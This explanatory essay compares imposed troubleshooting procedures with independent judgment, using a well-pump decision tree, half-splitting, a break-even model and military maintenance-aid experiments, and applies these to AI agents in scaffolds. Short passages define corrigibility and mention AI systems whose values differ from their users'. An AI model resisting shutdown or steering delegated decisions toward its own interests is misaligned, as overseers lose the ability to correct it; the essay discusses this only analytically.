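# Fixed Procedures and Independent Judgment in AI-Assisted Troubleshooting

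## What it means to impose a procedure on a troubleshooter

Troubleshooting is finding out why a system has stopped working as it should and then fixing it. Mechanics, plant operators and on-call website engineers do this work, and software built on language models now does some of it too. A troubleshooter can follow a *procedure*, a written sequence of checks and actions, often with branches, that specifies what to do next given the results so far. Or the troubleshooter can use *judgment* and choose the next check based on knowledge of the system and the available evidence. An *imposed procedure* is one that someone else chose and maintains, and that the troubleshooter has to follow because an employer expects it or because software allows nothing else.

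### One pump, two ways to fix it

A house draws its water from a well. Someone opens a tap, nothing comes out, and the electric pump at the bottom of the well does not start. The motor maker Franklin Electric has a checklist for this situation, which a drilling magazine reprinted as The Driller's *Submersible Motor Trouble-shooting* (2007). Five of its entries, in their printed order, make a small decision tree:

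1. Is the voltage at the line terminals within 10 percent of the rated figure? If not, call the power company.
2. Are the fuses and circuit breakers sound? If not, replace or reset them.
3. Does full voltage get past the pressure switch, which turns the pump on when pressure falls? If not, clean or replace the switch.
4. Is the wiring free of loose or corroded connections? If not, repair it.
5. Does the motor draw three to six times its normal current when it tries to start? If so, something has jammed the pump, perhaps sand, so pull it up and clear it. If not, replace the cable or the motor.

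Suppose sand has jammed a pump. A technician following a decision tree finds no fault at the first four questions, finds at the fifth that the pump is drawing heavy current, and pulls it up. The technician never needs to know why a jammed pump draws so much current.

A second technician has no tree and starts from how the system works. Electricity runs in a single line from the supply through the breaker, the pressure switch, a control box and a long cable to the motor, which turns an impeller that pushes the water. A motor that has power but cannot turn draws a very large current, and a motor without power draws none. One current reading at the motor lead therefore distinguishes a loss of power from a motor that cannot turn, and the second technician finds the jam with this first measurement. According to a manual for Crane pumps on ManualsOnline, a current within 20 percent of the "locked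 rotor" figure means the impeller is probably stuck, while zero may mean the overload protector has tripped.

That looks like a win for judgment, but it depends on the fault. With a blown fuse, the first technician is done at the second question, while the other one reads zero current and still has to search back along the line. Even the jam can mislead someone who reasons from incomplete knowledge. The heavy current lasts only until the overload protector cuts the power, and a technician who arrives a minute later reads zero and may go looking for a broken wire. (The Crane manual's remedy is to switch off, let the pump cool and measure again.)

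A worse weakness is that the tree's five questions leave out a failed control box, which Franklin's checklist includes. If the box fails, the technician with the tree gets four normal results, sees no heavy current at the fifth question and replaces a working motor. The second technician would find voltage going into the box and none coming out. The jam is a *covered fault*, one that the procedure's authors anticipated and for which its steps lead to the right answer. The failed control box is an *uncovered fault*, because the tree has no correct path for it.

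Manufacturers disagree about how much of the order of checks to fix in advance. Zoeller's *Pump System Troubleshooting* starts with a wiring diagram and a set of meters, and leaves the technician to work out whether the trouble is in the pump, the panel or the float switch. A. O. Smith's *Troubleshooting* begins by warning that no single ordered list of checks suits every motor problem.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how software teams diagnose failures in online services, defines a *fault* as a condition that can produce incorrect behaviour. In the pump example, the sand is a fault. A *symptom* is an observable result of the fault, such as the dry tap. A *test* is any observation whose result depends on which fault is present, and a *diagnosis* is an account, with evidence, of how the fault produced the symptom. *Repair*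 removes the fault. Resetting the breaker on a jammed pump might bring a few seconds of water, but it isn't a repair because the sand is still there.

How far back a diagnosis should go is partly a matter of convention. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on. For the pump, that might be a damaged well screen that let the sand in. According to *Diagnostic reasoning in action*, a report from the Danish laboratory Risø, the answer depends on whether the purpose is to compensate for a failure, repair it, explain it or punish somebody for it, so a householder who needs water tonight can stop once they have found the sand.

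### Three questions inside "procedure versus judgment"

Arguments about procedures and judgment tend to conflate three separate questions. A workplace can be strict on one and relaxed on another.

One difference is who chooses the next step. The decision tree's author made that choice before the pump failed, and the technician only supplies the answers. With Zoeller's wiring diagram, the technician chooses. Researchers who study repair work call the first kind of job aid a *directive aid* because it specifies the next check, and the second a *deductive aid* because it describes the system and leaves the order of checks open.

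A procedure can also be either advisory or enforced. The five questions could hang on the workshop wall as a reminder, or an employer could demand a signature after each one. American nuclear plants are close to the strict end. A training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes "continuous use" procedures, which operators must have in hand while they work. The operator circles each step before reading it, carries it out, and then draws a slash through the circle. "Reference use" procedures need only be at the job site, and staff carry out "information use" procedures from memory. Staff must comply with all three types, even when working from memory. *Guidance on the design, development, implementation & use of Electronic Procedures* (2025), which consultants prepared for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes a similar approach by British regulators. Working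 in accordance with a procedure does not always mean following a paper copy step by step. How staff use it should depend on the task, its importance for safety, the scope for error and the experience of the person doing it.

Procedures also differ in who may change them. A technician who discovers the missing control box may or may not be allowed to add a sixth question. At facilities that contractors run for the US Department of Energy, the contractor must certify every year that the operating procedures are current and accurate, according to *Corresponding DOE Programs and Requirements*.

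A right to depart from a rule is different from a right to rewrite it. The NRC lets licensed senior operators depart from a licence condition or technical specification in an emergency, if public health and safety require it and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. This does not change the rule for later use. Operators need no prior approval, but they must report the departure as soon as practical and within an hour at most.

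These distinctions matter when interpreting a report that "procedures helped" or "procedures hurt". A technician who writes her own checklist and always sticks to it is following a procedure that nobody imposed on her. Another technician may be free to choose her checks but not allowed to touch the motor. An experiment that compares a directive aid with a deductive one provides evidence about who should choose the next step, but it may provide very little about enforcement.

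### Where the next step comes from

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher, gave the best-known account of how skilled people decide what to do next. His earlier work included designing a reactor control room and studying how technicians debugged electronic circuits, as the blog post *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) distinguishes three levels of performance. *Skill-based* behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, like the hand movement that puts a meter probe on a terminal. *Rule-based* behaviour applies a stored rule to a familiar situation, such as suspecting a jam when a motor hums but does not turn. *Knowledge-based* behaviour begins when no rule fits, and the person has to state the goal, think through how the system works, and predict what each possible plan would do before trying it. Rasmussen stressed that the levels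 interact, and a single repair can involve all of them.

Following a procedure is rule-based, but independent judgment also relies heavily on habit, as well as on knowledge-based reasoning. In Rasmussen's account, a rule can come from experience, from somebody else's instructions, or from a problem that the person once solved by thinking. Someone who follows the pump tree is using another person's rules, while a veteran who is free to choose her own steps is mostly using rules of her own. According to a report on operator training from the Nordic research programme NKA, highly skilled troubleshooters in electronics, petrochemicals and aviation develop search strategies that can be very effective without resting on formal theory of the system.

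Each level also has its own typical errors. *Rasmussen*, a lecture slide by Johnson from the University of Glasgow, lists three at the rule-based level: misreading the situation, applying the wrong rule, and misremembering the right one. A written procedure protects well against misremembering, but much less against picking the wrong procedure.

Rasmussen used the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as his example. One operator, Frederick, told Congress that he had interpreted a high reading on a level gauge according to the emergency procedure, which was written for accidents that the designers had anticipated. This accident was different, and he drew the wrong inference from the reading. His colleague Faust described the crew of trained operators trying to work out which of several procedures covered what was happening, and said of the one they needed, "It has not been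 written, in fact." Rasmussen's point was that people find it hard to stop looking for a rule that does not exist.

Shepherd (1992), in *Training Process Control Skills*, observed that trainers in the process industries can rarely anticipate exactly which situations a plant operator will have to diagnose. He wanted operators to learn a strategy for analysing problems, probably in the form of rules, because he expected it to carry over to non-routine faults, whereas the ability to recognise familiar patterns would not.

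### When the troubleshooter is a machine

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it cannot read a meter. To become an *agent*, it needs surrounding software that runs a loop. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a loop in which the software gives the model the current state of the task, carries out any tool request in the model's output, and feeds the result back, repeating until the task is judged complete. For a pump with electronic sensors, the model might request the motor current, receive a figure far above normal, and then request the overload protector's status.

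The software around the model is called a *scaffold* or a *harness*. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) traces "scaffold" to the parts that developers assemble before the model runs, such as its standing instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" to the whole layer around the model. In practice the two overlap, and *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats them as near-synonyms. In the broad sense, a scaffold includes everything around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits. One of the eleven agents has a scaffold of only 100 lines of Python.

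Developers impose a procedure on an agent through the scaffold. They can paste the five pump questions into the instructions and hope the model follows them, or write software that withholds the fifth question until the model has reported on the fourth. The same model may behave quite differently under the two arrangements. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that developers also increasingly train models with particular scaffolds in place. Results attributed to the model therefore usually reflect the model and scaffold together.

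AI-assisted troubleshooting comes in two forms. In one, a machine directs a technician, who carries out each check it proposes and enters the reading. In the other, an agent chooses its own tests and does the diagnosis itself. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction in online services between a *copilot*, which gives advice that a human judges and acts on, and an operational agent, which pursues a goal by repeatedly observing and using tools. They contrast the agent with an older kind of diagnostic software, the fixed pipeline, which takes the same path through every incident.

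Their worked example shows why a fixed procedure can work poorly. A new release of a payment service never discards the objects it keeps in memory. Memory fills, payment calls slow down, and the checkout service keeps retrying them, which adds traffic and slows everything further. The engineer first sees an alert about response times. Restarting part of the service helps for a while, much like resetting the breaker on the jammed pump, but the fix is to roll back the release.

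An agent can have complete freedom to choose its next test while a human controls every repair, because freedom to investigate and permission to act are granted separately. Zhao and colleagues rank systems by the most that each does without a new human decision, from scoring data supplied by someone else up to carrying out pre-approved, reversible repairs. They audited 22 systems that use language models. Fourteen were copilots, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes under tight restrictions.

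### Why supervisors care

A procedure makes work predictable. The supervisor of the first pump technician can read the five questions and know in advance what the technician will do. Later she can compare the record with the procedure and measure *adherence*, how closely the steps carried out match the steps prescribed. To assess the second technician, she would have to know enough about pumps to tell whether each choice was sensible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers procedures one of the main ways nuclear plant managers communicate their standards and expectations. Canada's nuclear regulator makes adherence part of its compliance programme, and McRobbie and Fiset's *Lessons Learned in Reviewing Processes Supporting Procedural Adherence* presents the model the regulator's inspectors use to review how plants support it. Procedures are, if anything, more attractive when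 the troubleshooter is an agent, which can work through more checks in an hour than its supervisor has time to review.

The drawback of imposing a procedure is that its authors' mistakes go into every run. A hundred technicians using their own judgment will make errors, but not all the same error. If all hundred follow the five-question tree when the control box has failed, every one of them will replace a good motor, and their records will show perfect adherence. Copying the tree into the scaffold of an agent that looks after thousands of pumps makes this worse, since there may be no experienced technician on site to say that the box is probably at fault. How much harm the mistakes do overall depends on how often faults occur that the procedure doesn't cover, and on how good the troubleshooter's judgment would have been.

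Bad procedures also reduce the predictability that procedures are meant to provide. HPOG (2021), an oil and gas industry group concerned with human performance, reports that investigations of major incidents often find poor management of procedures to be a main contributing factor. Irrelevant procedures encourage people to deviate, and contradictory ones force them to adapt. A supervisor who assumes the crew is following the procedure may then be wrong about what they are doing.

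People also care whether AI agents follow procedures because they care about *corrigibility*, an agent's disposition to let those responsible for it stop, correct or change it, without resisting or evading them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, announced the idea in *New paper* (2014). In the version that Nayebi (2026) restates, the first requirement is that the agent willingly shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button. An agent could fail this requirement even if it followed every step of the pump tree, and could meet it even if it skipped a pointless check.

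## A simple model of when a fixed procedure does better than judgment

Someone writing a procedure has more time than a technician repairing a broken pump. The writer can find out which parts fail most often, work out a good order of checks, and write it down once for everybody. For some equipment, the best order is easy to calculate.

### Building an efficient procedure

Many machines contain a chain of components in which each one passes its output to the next. *Systematic trouble shooting and half-split technique* (Miller, Folley and Smith, 1953), a report for the US Air Force, dealt with finding the bad component in such a chain. The half-split technique is to test the signal at the middle of the chain. If the signal is good, the fault is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The technician then tests the middle of the suspect half, and repeats this until one component remains.

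Suppose one component in a chain of eight has failed, and it is number 6. The technician tests between components 4 and 5 and finds a good signal, so the fault is somewhere from 5 to 8. A bad signal between 6 and 7 narrows it to 5 or 6. A good signal between 5 and 6 leaves only number 6. Three tests are enough wherever the fault is, because each test halves the number of components that could be at fault, from eight to four to two to one. A technician who starts at the input and tests after every component needs about 4.4 tests on average, and seven if the fault is in either of the last two.

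The advantage grows with the length of the chain. EC&M's *The Beauty of Half-Splitting* gives the example of a machine that will not run because one of 20 door switches in series has stayed open. An electrician who tests ten together, then five, and so on needs at most five checks, while testing them one at a time could take 19. A military manual's page on the *Half-Split Method of Troubleshooting* notes that the saving varies with the length of the faulty path and the location of the fault. If the first switch is the bad one, an electrician who tests them in order finds it on the first check.

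Czeh (1957), in *Studies of Complex Behavior and Their Relation to Trouble Shooting*, reviewed this research for the US Army and noted that nobody seemed to have compared the half-split technique with any other in an experiment. The closest he found was a 1956 report by Bryan, who classified the first five actions of men troubleshooting radios. Men who used any of four systematic methods located more faults than men with no apparent system, and those who started in the middle needed fewer checks than the rest. But the men had picked their own methods, so better troubleshooters may have preferred better methods.

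Halving the number of components works best when they are all equally likely to fail. When they aren't, the technician should split the *probability* in half instead. Information theory makes this precise. If a test has probability p of coming out bad, the information it is expected to provide, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A test with two possible results provides the most information, one bit, when both results are equally likely. Finding one faulty component among eight equally likely ones takes three bits. A test at the midpoint provides one bit, but a test after the first component provides only 0.54, because seven times out of eight it comes out good and rules out just one component. Now suppose that component 1 causes half of all failures and the other seven share the rest equally. A test after component 1 then provides one bit, while the midpoint test provides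 0.86. Starting with component 1 and then splitting the others as evenly as possible takes 2.4 tests on average instead of three.

Tests also take different amounts of time. Suppose the probabilities are equal again, but the midpoint is behind a panel that takes 20 minutes to remove, while a test after component 3 takes five minutes. The test after component 3 provides 0.95 bits, nearly as much as the midpoint test, in a quarter of the time. It therefore makes sense to choose the test with the most expected information per minute. Because this rule is applied one test at a time, it doesn't always produce the fastest possible tree, but it usually produces a reasonable one. Czeh thought it should be possible to apply information theory to troubleshooting equipment with a complete record of past failures, and he pointed to a 1955 paper by Stolurow and colleagues that treated the efficient course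 of action as a joint function of probability and cost. The pump checklist follows similar logic, whether or not anyone at Franklin calculated it. Quick checks on the voltage and fuses come first, and pulling up the pump comes last.

None of this settles whether to impose the resulting procedure. A technician who understands half-splitting can apply it to a new chain using her own judgment. An author can also print the tree for one chain, so that a technician who has never heard of half-splitting makes the same three tests. (Miller and colleagues left basic electronics off their list of what a troubleshooter needs to know.) The two technicians differ when the fault is outside the chain. If the signal entering component 1 is already bad, all three tests come out bad and the printed tree leads to component 1. Each of the tree's eight endings identifies one of the eight components as faulty,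 so the tree cannot identify a fault elsewhere.

### The break-even point

The model in this section illustrates how common such faults have to be before judgment does better. Its numbers are made up.

Let s be the share of faults that the procedure covers. Let Pc and Pn be the procedure's success rates on covered and uncovered faults, and let Jc and Jn be the success rates of a troubleshooter who uses judgment on the same faults. Someone who always follows the procedure fixes sPc + (1 − s)Pn of all faults. Someone who always uses judgment fixes sJc + (1 − s)Jn. The procedure does better when

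s(Pc − Jc) > (1 − s)(Jn − Pn)

The left side is what the procedure gains on covered faults, and the right side is what it loses on uncovered ones.

Suppose technicians fix 95 percent of covered faults when they follow the procedure and 75 percent when they use their own judgment, because they skip checks and jump to conclusions. On uncovered faults, they fix 50 percent using judgment and 10 percent following the procedure, where a fix takes luck, such as reseating a loose connector while replacing the wrong part. Following the procedure therefore raises the chance of a fix by 20 percentage points on covered faults and lowers it by 40 points on uncovered ones. The two approaches break even when covered faults are twice as common as uncovered ones, at s ≈ 0.67.

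| Share of covered faults (s) | Always follow the procedure | Always use judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 86.5% fixed | 72.5% fixed |
| 0.67 | 66.7% fixed | 66.7% fixed |
| 0.60 | 61.0% fixed | 65.0% fixed |

The break-even point depends on the troubleshooter's skill. It rises to 0.80 for an expert whose judgment fixes 85 percent of covered faults, and drops to 0.50 for a novice who can fix only 30 percent of uncovered faults. The same procedure could therefore help the novice and hinder the expert in the same workshop.

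Experimenters can measure the success rates, and some have done so by testing trainees on familiar and new faults, but s depends on the workplace and is harder to measure. Repair records provide an estimate, but it is probably too high, since the people who wrote the procedure had many of those same faults in mind.

### Letting the troubleshooter depart

Most workplaces fall somewhere between always and never. The technician follows the procedure by default but can leave it when it doesn't seem to fit. Let d be the probability that she departs from it on an uncovered fault, where departing is the right choice, and f the probability that she departs on a covered fault, where it isn't. Once she departs, she succeeds at the rate of her own judgment. Compared with strict adherence, discretion gains (1 − s)d(Jn − Pn) and loses sf(Pc − Jc), so it pays only if

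d/f > s(Pc − Jc) / ((1 − s)(Jn − Pn))

The ratio d/f measures how well she can tell that a fault is uncovered. With the numbers above, discretion helps at s = 0.9 only if she is more than 4.5 times as likely to depart on an uncovered fault as on a covered one. At s = 0.6, the ratio only has to exceed 0.75. Departing at random gives a ratio of one, so even random departures would help at s = 0.6. This is because judgment does better overall at that value, as the table shows, so any random mixture of judgment and the procedure does better than the procedure alone.

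Consider 1,000 faults at s = 0.9, and a technician who departs from the procedure on 60 percent of the uncovered faults and 10 percent of the covered ones. Her 60 justified departures lead to 24 extra repairs and her 90 unjustified ones lose 18, for a net gain of six. But 60 percent of her departures were mistakes, and a supervisor who looked only at that rate would probably take her discretion away. If she departed on 20 percent of the covered faults, the supervisor would be right to do so, because her departures would cause a net loss of 12 repairs.

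Economists have a rule of the same form. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, Heiner (1983) argued that people with limited ability to read their situation can do better with fewer options. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, restates Heiner's condition for when an action is worth having available. The probability of taking the action when the time is right, divided by the probability of taking it when the time is wrong, must exceed the odds against the time being right multiplied by the ratio of the loss to the gain. In the troubleshooting model, the action is departing from the procedure, and the time is right when the procedure doesn't cover the fault.

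By Heiner's argument, unfamiliar faults do not always favour judgment. When more faults are unfamiliar, s is lower, and so is the ratio that discretion requires. But if the faults are also more confusing, the troubleshooter's judgment gets worse, and so does her ability to tell when the procedure fits. At s = 0.5 with Jn down to 0.15, the required ratio is back up to four. Langlois concludes that predictable behaviour makes sense both when nothing changes and when there is too much change for the person to keep up with, though the rules will differ. In one of his examples, an action that matches the situation scores 3, a mismatch scores 0, and a generic action always scores 2. Someone who can match less than two thirds of the time does better on average with the generic action. For a technician, the generic action might be replacing the whole pump and control box together, which is wasteful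 but works for many different faults.

An AI agent's d and f depend partly on its instructions. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should act and when they should ask first, found that three models applied explicit written rules almost perfectly, with 97 to 100 percent accuracy averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. The gaps appeared where the delegation was ambiguous. The result suggests that developers can get reliable departures from a procedure by writing the exceptions down, although asking isn't the same as departing. This doesn't help with faults that nobody anticipated. The study also found signs that models are more cautious when deciding about a proposed action than when carrying out a task, so estimates of d and f should come from watching agents work.

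### When a mistake cannot be undone

So far, the only loss from an unjustified departure has been a lower chance of a successful repair. Suppose one in twenty of these departures also causes damage as bad as ten failed repairs. This raises the average loss by 0.5, from 0.2 to 0.7. At s = 0.9, the ratio that discretion requires rises from 4.5 to almost 16. At s = 0.6, it rises from 0.75 to 2.6, so departing at random no longer helps.

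Given what she has found so far, the technician should depart from the procedure if the probability that the procedure doesn't cover the fault is high enough. Without the risk of damage, one in three is enough, because departing gains twice as much when she is right as it loses when she is wrong. With the risk, she needs to be about 64 percent sure. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a similar threshold for AI agents' permissions. An agent may act alone only if the probability that an action meets all the relevant conditions reaches the threshold, which never falls as the action's severity rises. At the boundary, the agent has to ask, and beyond it, the agent has to escalate or do nothing.

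High stakes alone are not an argument for strict adherence, however, because the result depends heavily on which actions risk damage. If justified departures carry the same risk, the gain of 0.4 becomes a loss of 0.1, and discretion doesn't improve on the procedure however good the technician is at spotting uncovered faults. If the danger comes from applying the procedure to a fault it wasn't written for, as at Three Mile Island, the required ratio at s = 0.9 falls from 4.5 to 2.

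The risk of irreversible damage is also a reason to allow independent testing more readily than independent repairs. Reading the motor current out of order takes a few minutes, whereas pulling up the pump can take a day and may damage the cable.

### Formulas, experts and broken legs

Psychologists have studied a similar question since 1954, when Paul Meehl published a comparison of clinical and statistical prediction. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included grades, violence and whether offenders would reoffend. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A later review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies,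 mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, human judges did better in eight, and 65 showed no real difference.

Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In a study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality test scores. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgments and applied it to new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions. This is a good reason to expect Pc to exceed Jc. A written procedure based on what an expert normally does might do better than the expert on covered faults.

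Meehl allowed for exceptions. In his famous example, a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula. The broken leg is the ideal case for discretion because it is easy to confirm, is missing from the formula, and nearly rules out the trip. Scorch marks on a control box would be the same kind of reason to depart from the five-question pump tree.

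But people see broken legs where there are none. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90 percent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent performed better than the algorithm. In the model's terms, most judges had a d/f of about one. This suggests giving discretion to people whose past departures turned out well, rather than to everyone of a certain rank, although building that record requires letting them depart first.

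How far this applies to repair work depends on when judgment is reliable. Kahneman had documented errors in intuition, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must provide valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next. The expert also needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those relationships. Firefighting and nursing come fairly close to meeting both conditions, unlike stock picking.

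Troubleshooting seems to meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. A jammed motor draws a heavy current for physical reasons, and the technician soon finds out whether the repair worked. But technicians get most of their practice on common faults, which the procedure is likely to cover too. Nobody gets much practice on rare faults, so solving them has to come from reasoning about how the system works, and meeting the two conditions doesn't show that this reasoning is reliable. Intuition may therefore be most reliable on common faults, where it adds the least to the procedure.

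They also warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right. Experts are better at noticing that a situation is abnormal than at telling which of their own hunches are sound. A technician has a better reason to depart from the procedure when a reading contradicts it than when she just feels sure the motor is at fault.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats the success rates as fixed, but they can change with practice. A technician who only answers the tree's questions gets little practice at choosing tests, so her judgment on uncovered faults may decline just as the organisation comes to depend on it. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions. The model also leaves out what people learn from departures. If a technician finds the failed control box by departing from the tree, and the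 tree's author adds a sixth question, the tree covers that fault from then on, so one successful departure can be worth far more than one repair.

Systems also change, and each change can turn covered faults into uncovered ones. Suppose s starts at 0.9 and 5 percent of the covered faults become uncovered every year. With the original success rates, judgment overtakes the unchanged procedure after about six years. One of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using an algorithm is that changing circumstances are unlikely to make it obsolete, and they want people to keep monitoring both the algorithm and its environment.

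Another assumption is that the troubleshooter wants only to fix the fault. A contractor who earns money on each new motor has a reason to discover that motors need replacing. *Delegation without Priors* (2026), a paper in economic theory, describes the dilemma: discretion makes use of what the agent knows but also lets the agent steer the decision toward its own interests. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that handing over particular kinds of problem can still be rational when an AI system's values differ moderately from its user's, provided the system is sufficiently more accurate or can do more. Handing over everything requires near-perfect alignment. (The off-switch game, a model of whether a machine should let a person switch it off, deals with a related problem.)

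Finally, a procedure can be wrong about faults it was written to handle. It might give the wrong voltage limit or send the technician to the wrong terminal. In the model, these count as uncovered faults because the steps don't lead to the right answer, but they are harder to spot than faults the procedure leaves out. The procedure appears to fit, so the technician has little reason to depart from it, and d is likely to be low. Bad readings cause similar trouble, and according to Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, sensor failures are among the most common equipment failures in the process industries. Large plants also tend to have several faults at once, while the half-split technique assumes there is only one. If two of the 20 door switches are open, the electrician can follow the method correctly, replace a faulty switch, and still have a machine that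 won't start.

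## Experiments with step-by-step aids for repair technicians

The model's break-even point depends partly on how much a procedure raises the success rate on the faults it covers. From the 1960s, the American armed forces paid for experiments that measured this with real technicians and equipment. Their interest was largely financial. According to *Impact of Advanced Maintenance Data and Task Oriented Training Technologies* (Foley, 1978), supporting a recruit cost about $15,000 a year, and training took so long that a four-year enlistment sometimes produced only one year of useful maintenance work. A directive aid, which specifies the next check, might make recruits useful much sooner. Foley worked at the Air Force laboratory that developed several of these aids and openly advocated them, so the results he reports deserve more weight than his conclusions.

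### Beginners with an aid against experienced technicians

Elliott and Joyce (1971) gave 20 high-school students 12 hours of training and a directive aid, and compared them with 41 Air Force technicians on 13 troubleshooting problems. The students located faults faster, but the technicians repaired them faster and made fewer errors. The aid seems to have made up for the students not knowing where to look, but not for their lack of practice with the equipment.

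However, the two groups had different tasks and were scored differently. The time to locate a fault depends on when timing starts and how precisely the troubleshooter must identify the bad part, and the number of errors depends on how many steps the task has. Unless these conditions match, a gap between the groups may come from the test itself. The students also had the aid while the technicians did not. Without a group of technicians using the aid, or of students working without it, nobody can tell how much of the students' speed came from the aid.

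Foley gives success rates from two earlier studies in the same line of research. Using a directive aid, students with high aptitude scores found 93 percent of the faults, and students with middling scores found 83 percent. Experienced Air Force technicians using conventional manuals found 84 percent.

A much larger Air Force project, PIMO, more clearly separated the effect of the aid from that of the technician's experience. It cost $2.7 million and tested step-by-step instructions for jobs other than troubleshooting, such as adjusting or replacing parts of the C-141 transport aircraft. Specialists with about 19 months' experience made errors with the ordinary manuals but none with the new instructions, and they took about the same time with both. Apprentices who had never done the jobs also made no errors with the instructions, and were slightly faster than the specialists. Another group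 of apprentices, who had only the manuals, could not complete two of the three jobs. People from unrelated occupations did about as well with the instructions as the apprentices.

The Navy got similar results with an auxiliary power unit that needed both electrical and engine specialists. The experimenters had each kind of specialist do both kinds of job, so each person was experienced on some tasks and a beginner on others. Beginners with step-by-step aids made no more errors than experienced people with manuals. Experienced people made no errors with the aids but took longer than with the manuals.

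These two trials show that written steps can prevent errors even among people who know the job, but neither tested diagnosis. Replacing a part follows the same sequence every time, whereas in troubleshooting the next step depends on the last result, so whoever writes the procedure has to work out every branch in advance.

### How much detail a beginner needs

A *fully proceduralised* aid, as researchers called it, leaves almost nothing to the user's judgment. In the format that came out of PIMO, each instruction has at most three sentences and 25 words. Each sentence has at most ten words and begins with an action verb from a standard list. A picture shows where to find every part mentioned in the instruction. Troubleshooting instructions also branch, either along lines on a chart or through references to other pages. A *logic tree*, much like the decision tree for the pump, is also a directive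 aid, but it usually gives less help with carrying out each test.

Potter and Thomas (1976) compared both kinds of aid with the Air Force's standard manuals, called technical orders. Technicians had to find faults in a Doppler radar and its computer, which Potter, Hubbert and colleagues (1976), in *Evaluation of Three Types of Technical Data for Troubleshooting*, describe as moderately complex. Some of the work was at the organisational level, where technicians service equipment on the aircraft, and some at the intermediate level, where they repair units in a workshop. The inexperienced group had up to six months on the job. Foley reports these results for them, along with what each aid cost to develop:

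| | Fully proceduralised aid | Logic tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found, organisational level | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| Faults found, intermediate level | 88.8% | 60.6% |
| Unneeded parts used per fault, organisational level | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Unneeded parts used per fault, intermediate level | 1.44 | 2.22 |
| Development cost, organisational level | $14,451 | $7,593 |
| Development cost, intermediate level | $164,680 | $111,076 |

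The extra detail apparently helped most in the workshop, where the gap was 28 percentage points. But the logic trees for workshop use had no pictures showing where parts were, which may account for some of the larger gap. The trees for use on the aircraft did have pictures, and the company that wrote them had written fully proceduralised aids before and put in nearly as much detail. Foley's summary doesn't give group sizes, so it is hard to tell how much of the 11-point gap on the aircraft was due to chance.

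The inexperienced technicians had finished 36 weeks of conventional, theory-based schooling, and everyone in the study scored at or above the 80th percentile for electronic aptitude. No inexperienced technician used the technical orders. The study therefore compares one directive aid with another for beginners, but doesn't show how they would have done if they had chosen their own checks.

Experienced technicians used all three aids, and on the aircraft they did quite well with any of them. In the workshop, where the equipment was harder, they did far better with either directive aid than with the technical orders, so they still needed help despite their experience. They found somewhat more faults with fully proceduralised aids than with logic trees. The number of unneeded parts they used was about the same, though slightly lower with logic trees.

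The Air Force command responsible for technical manuals chose logic trees, which were cheaper. Foley objected that this made sense only if the users would always be as able, well trained and experienced as current staff, and he expected the number of young Americans to fall. His argument holds for spending on parts. Suppose, for illustration, that an unneeded part costs $500. In the workshop, beginners using the fully proceduralised aid would save $390 per fault, recovering the extra $53,604 it cost to develop after about 140 faults. If experienced technicians did all the work, the savings on parts would never cover that extra cost.

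Foley's advocacy is more obvious where he had no data. The Army had developed a rival aid called FORECAST, built around a block diagram showing each block's normal input and output. Foley estimated that fully proceduralised aids would be somewhat better for new recruits, but acknowledged that nobody had compared the two. In *Executive Summary Concerning the Impact of Advanced Maintenance Data* (Foley, 1978), he complained that most past attempts to introduce the new aids had "watered down" the technology. That may be true, but it makes his position hard to test, because he can blame any disappointing result on poor implementation.

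### Average recruits and a missing control group

Directive aids can reduce the need for skilled people only if they work for recruits with ordinary aptitude scores. The Navy tested this with equipment that records sonar signals on an aircraft. It normally took recruits from the 84th percentile and above and trained them for 24 weeks to work on the aircraft or 36 weeks to work in the workshop. For the experiment, it took trainees from about the 40th to the 50th percentile and gave them 13 or 16 weeks of practical training and fully proceduralised aids.

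The trainees completed 84.1 percent of the test problems, which included both faults and routine jobs such as alignment. Foley considered this impressive, especially given how badly the training had gone. The materials arrived about a month late, and 41 trainees had to share one sonar system, so the instructors taught around the clock in three shifts.

But the Navy never completed the comparison it had planned with conventionally trained technicians who used ordinary manuals. Foley instead compared the trainees with the beginners in Potter and Thomas's study, who had found about 88 percent of the faults. Those beginners worked on different equipment and different problems, so the comparison can't show whether the Navy's trainees, with their shorter training, completed more or fewer problems than conventionally trained technicians would have.

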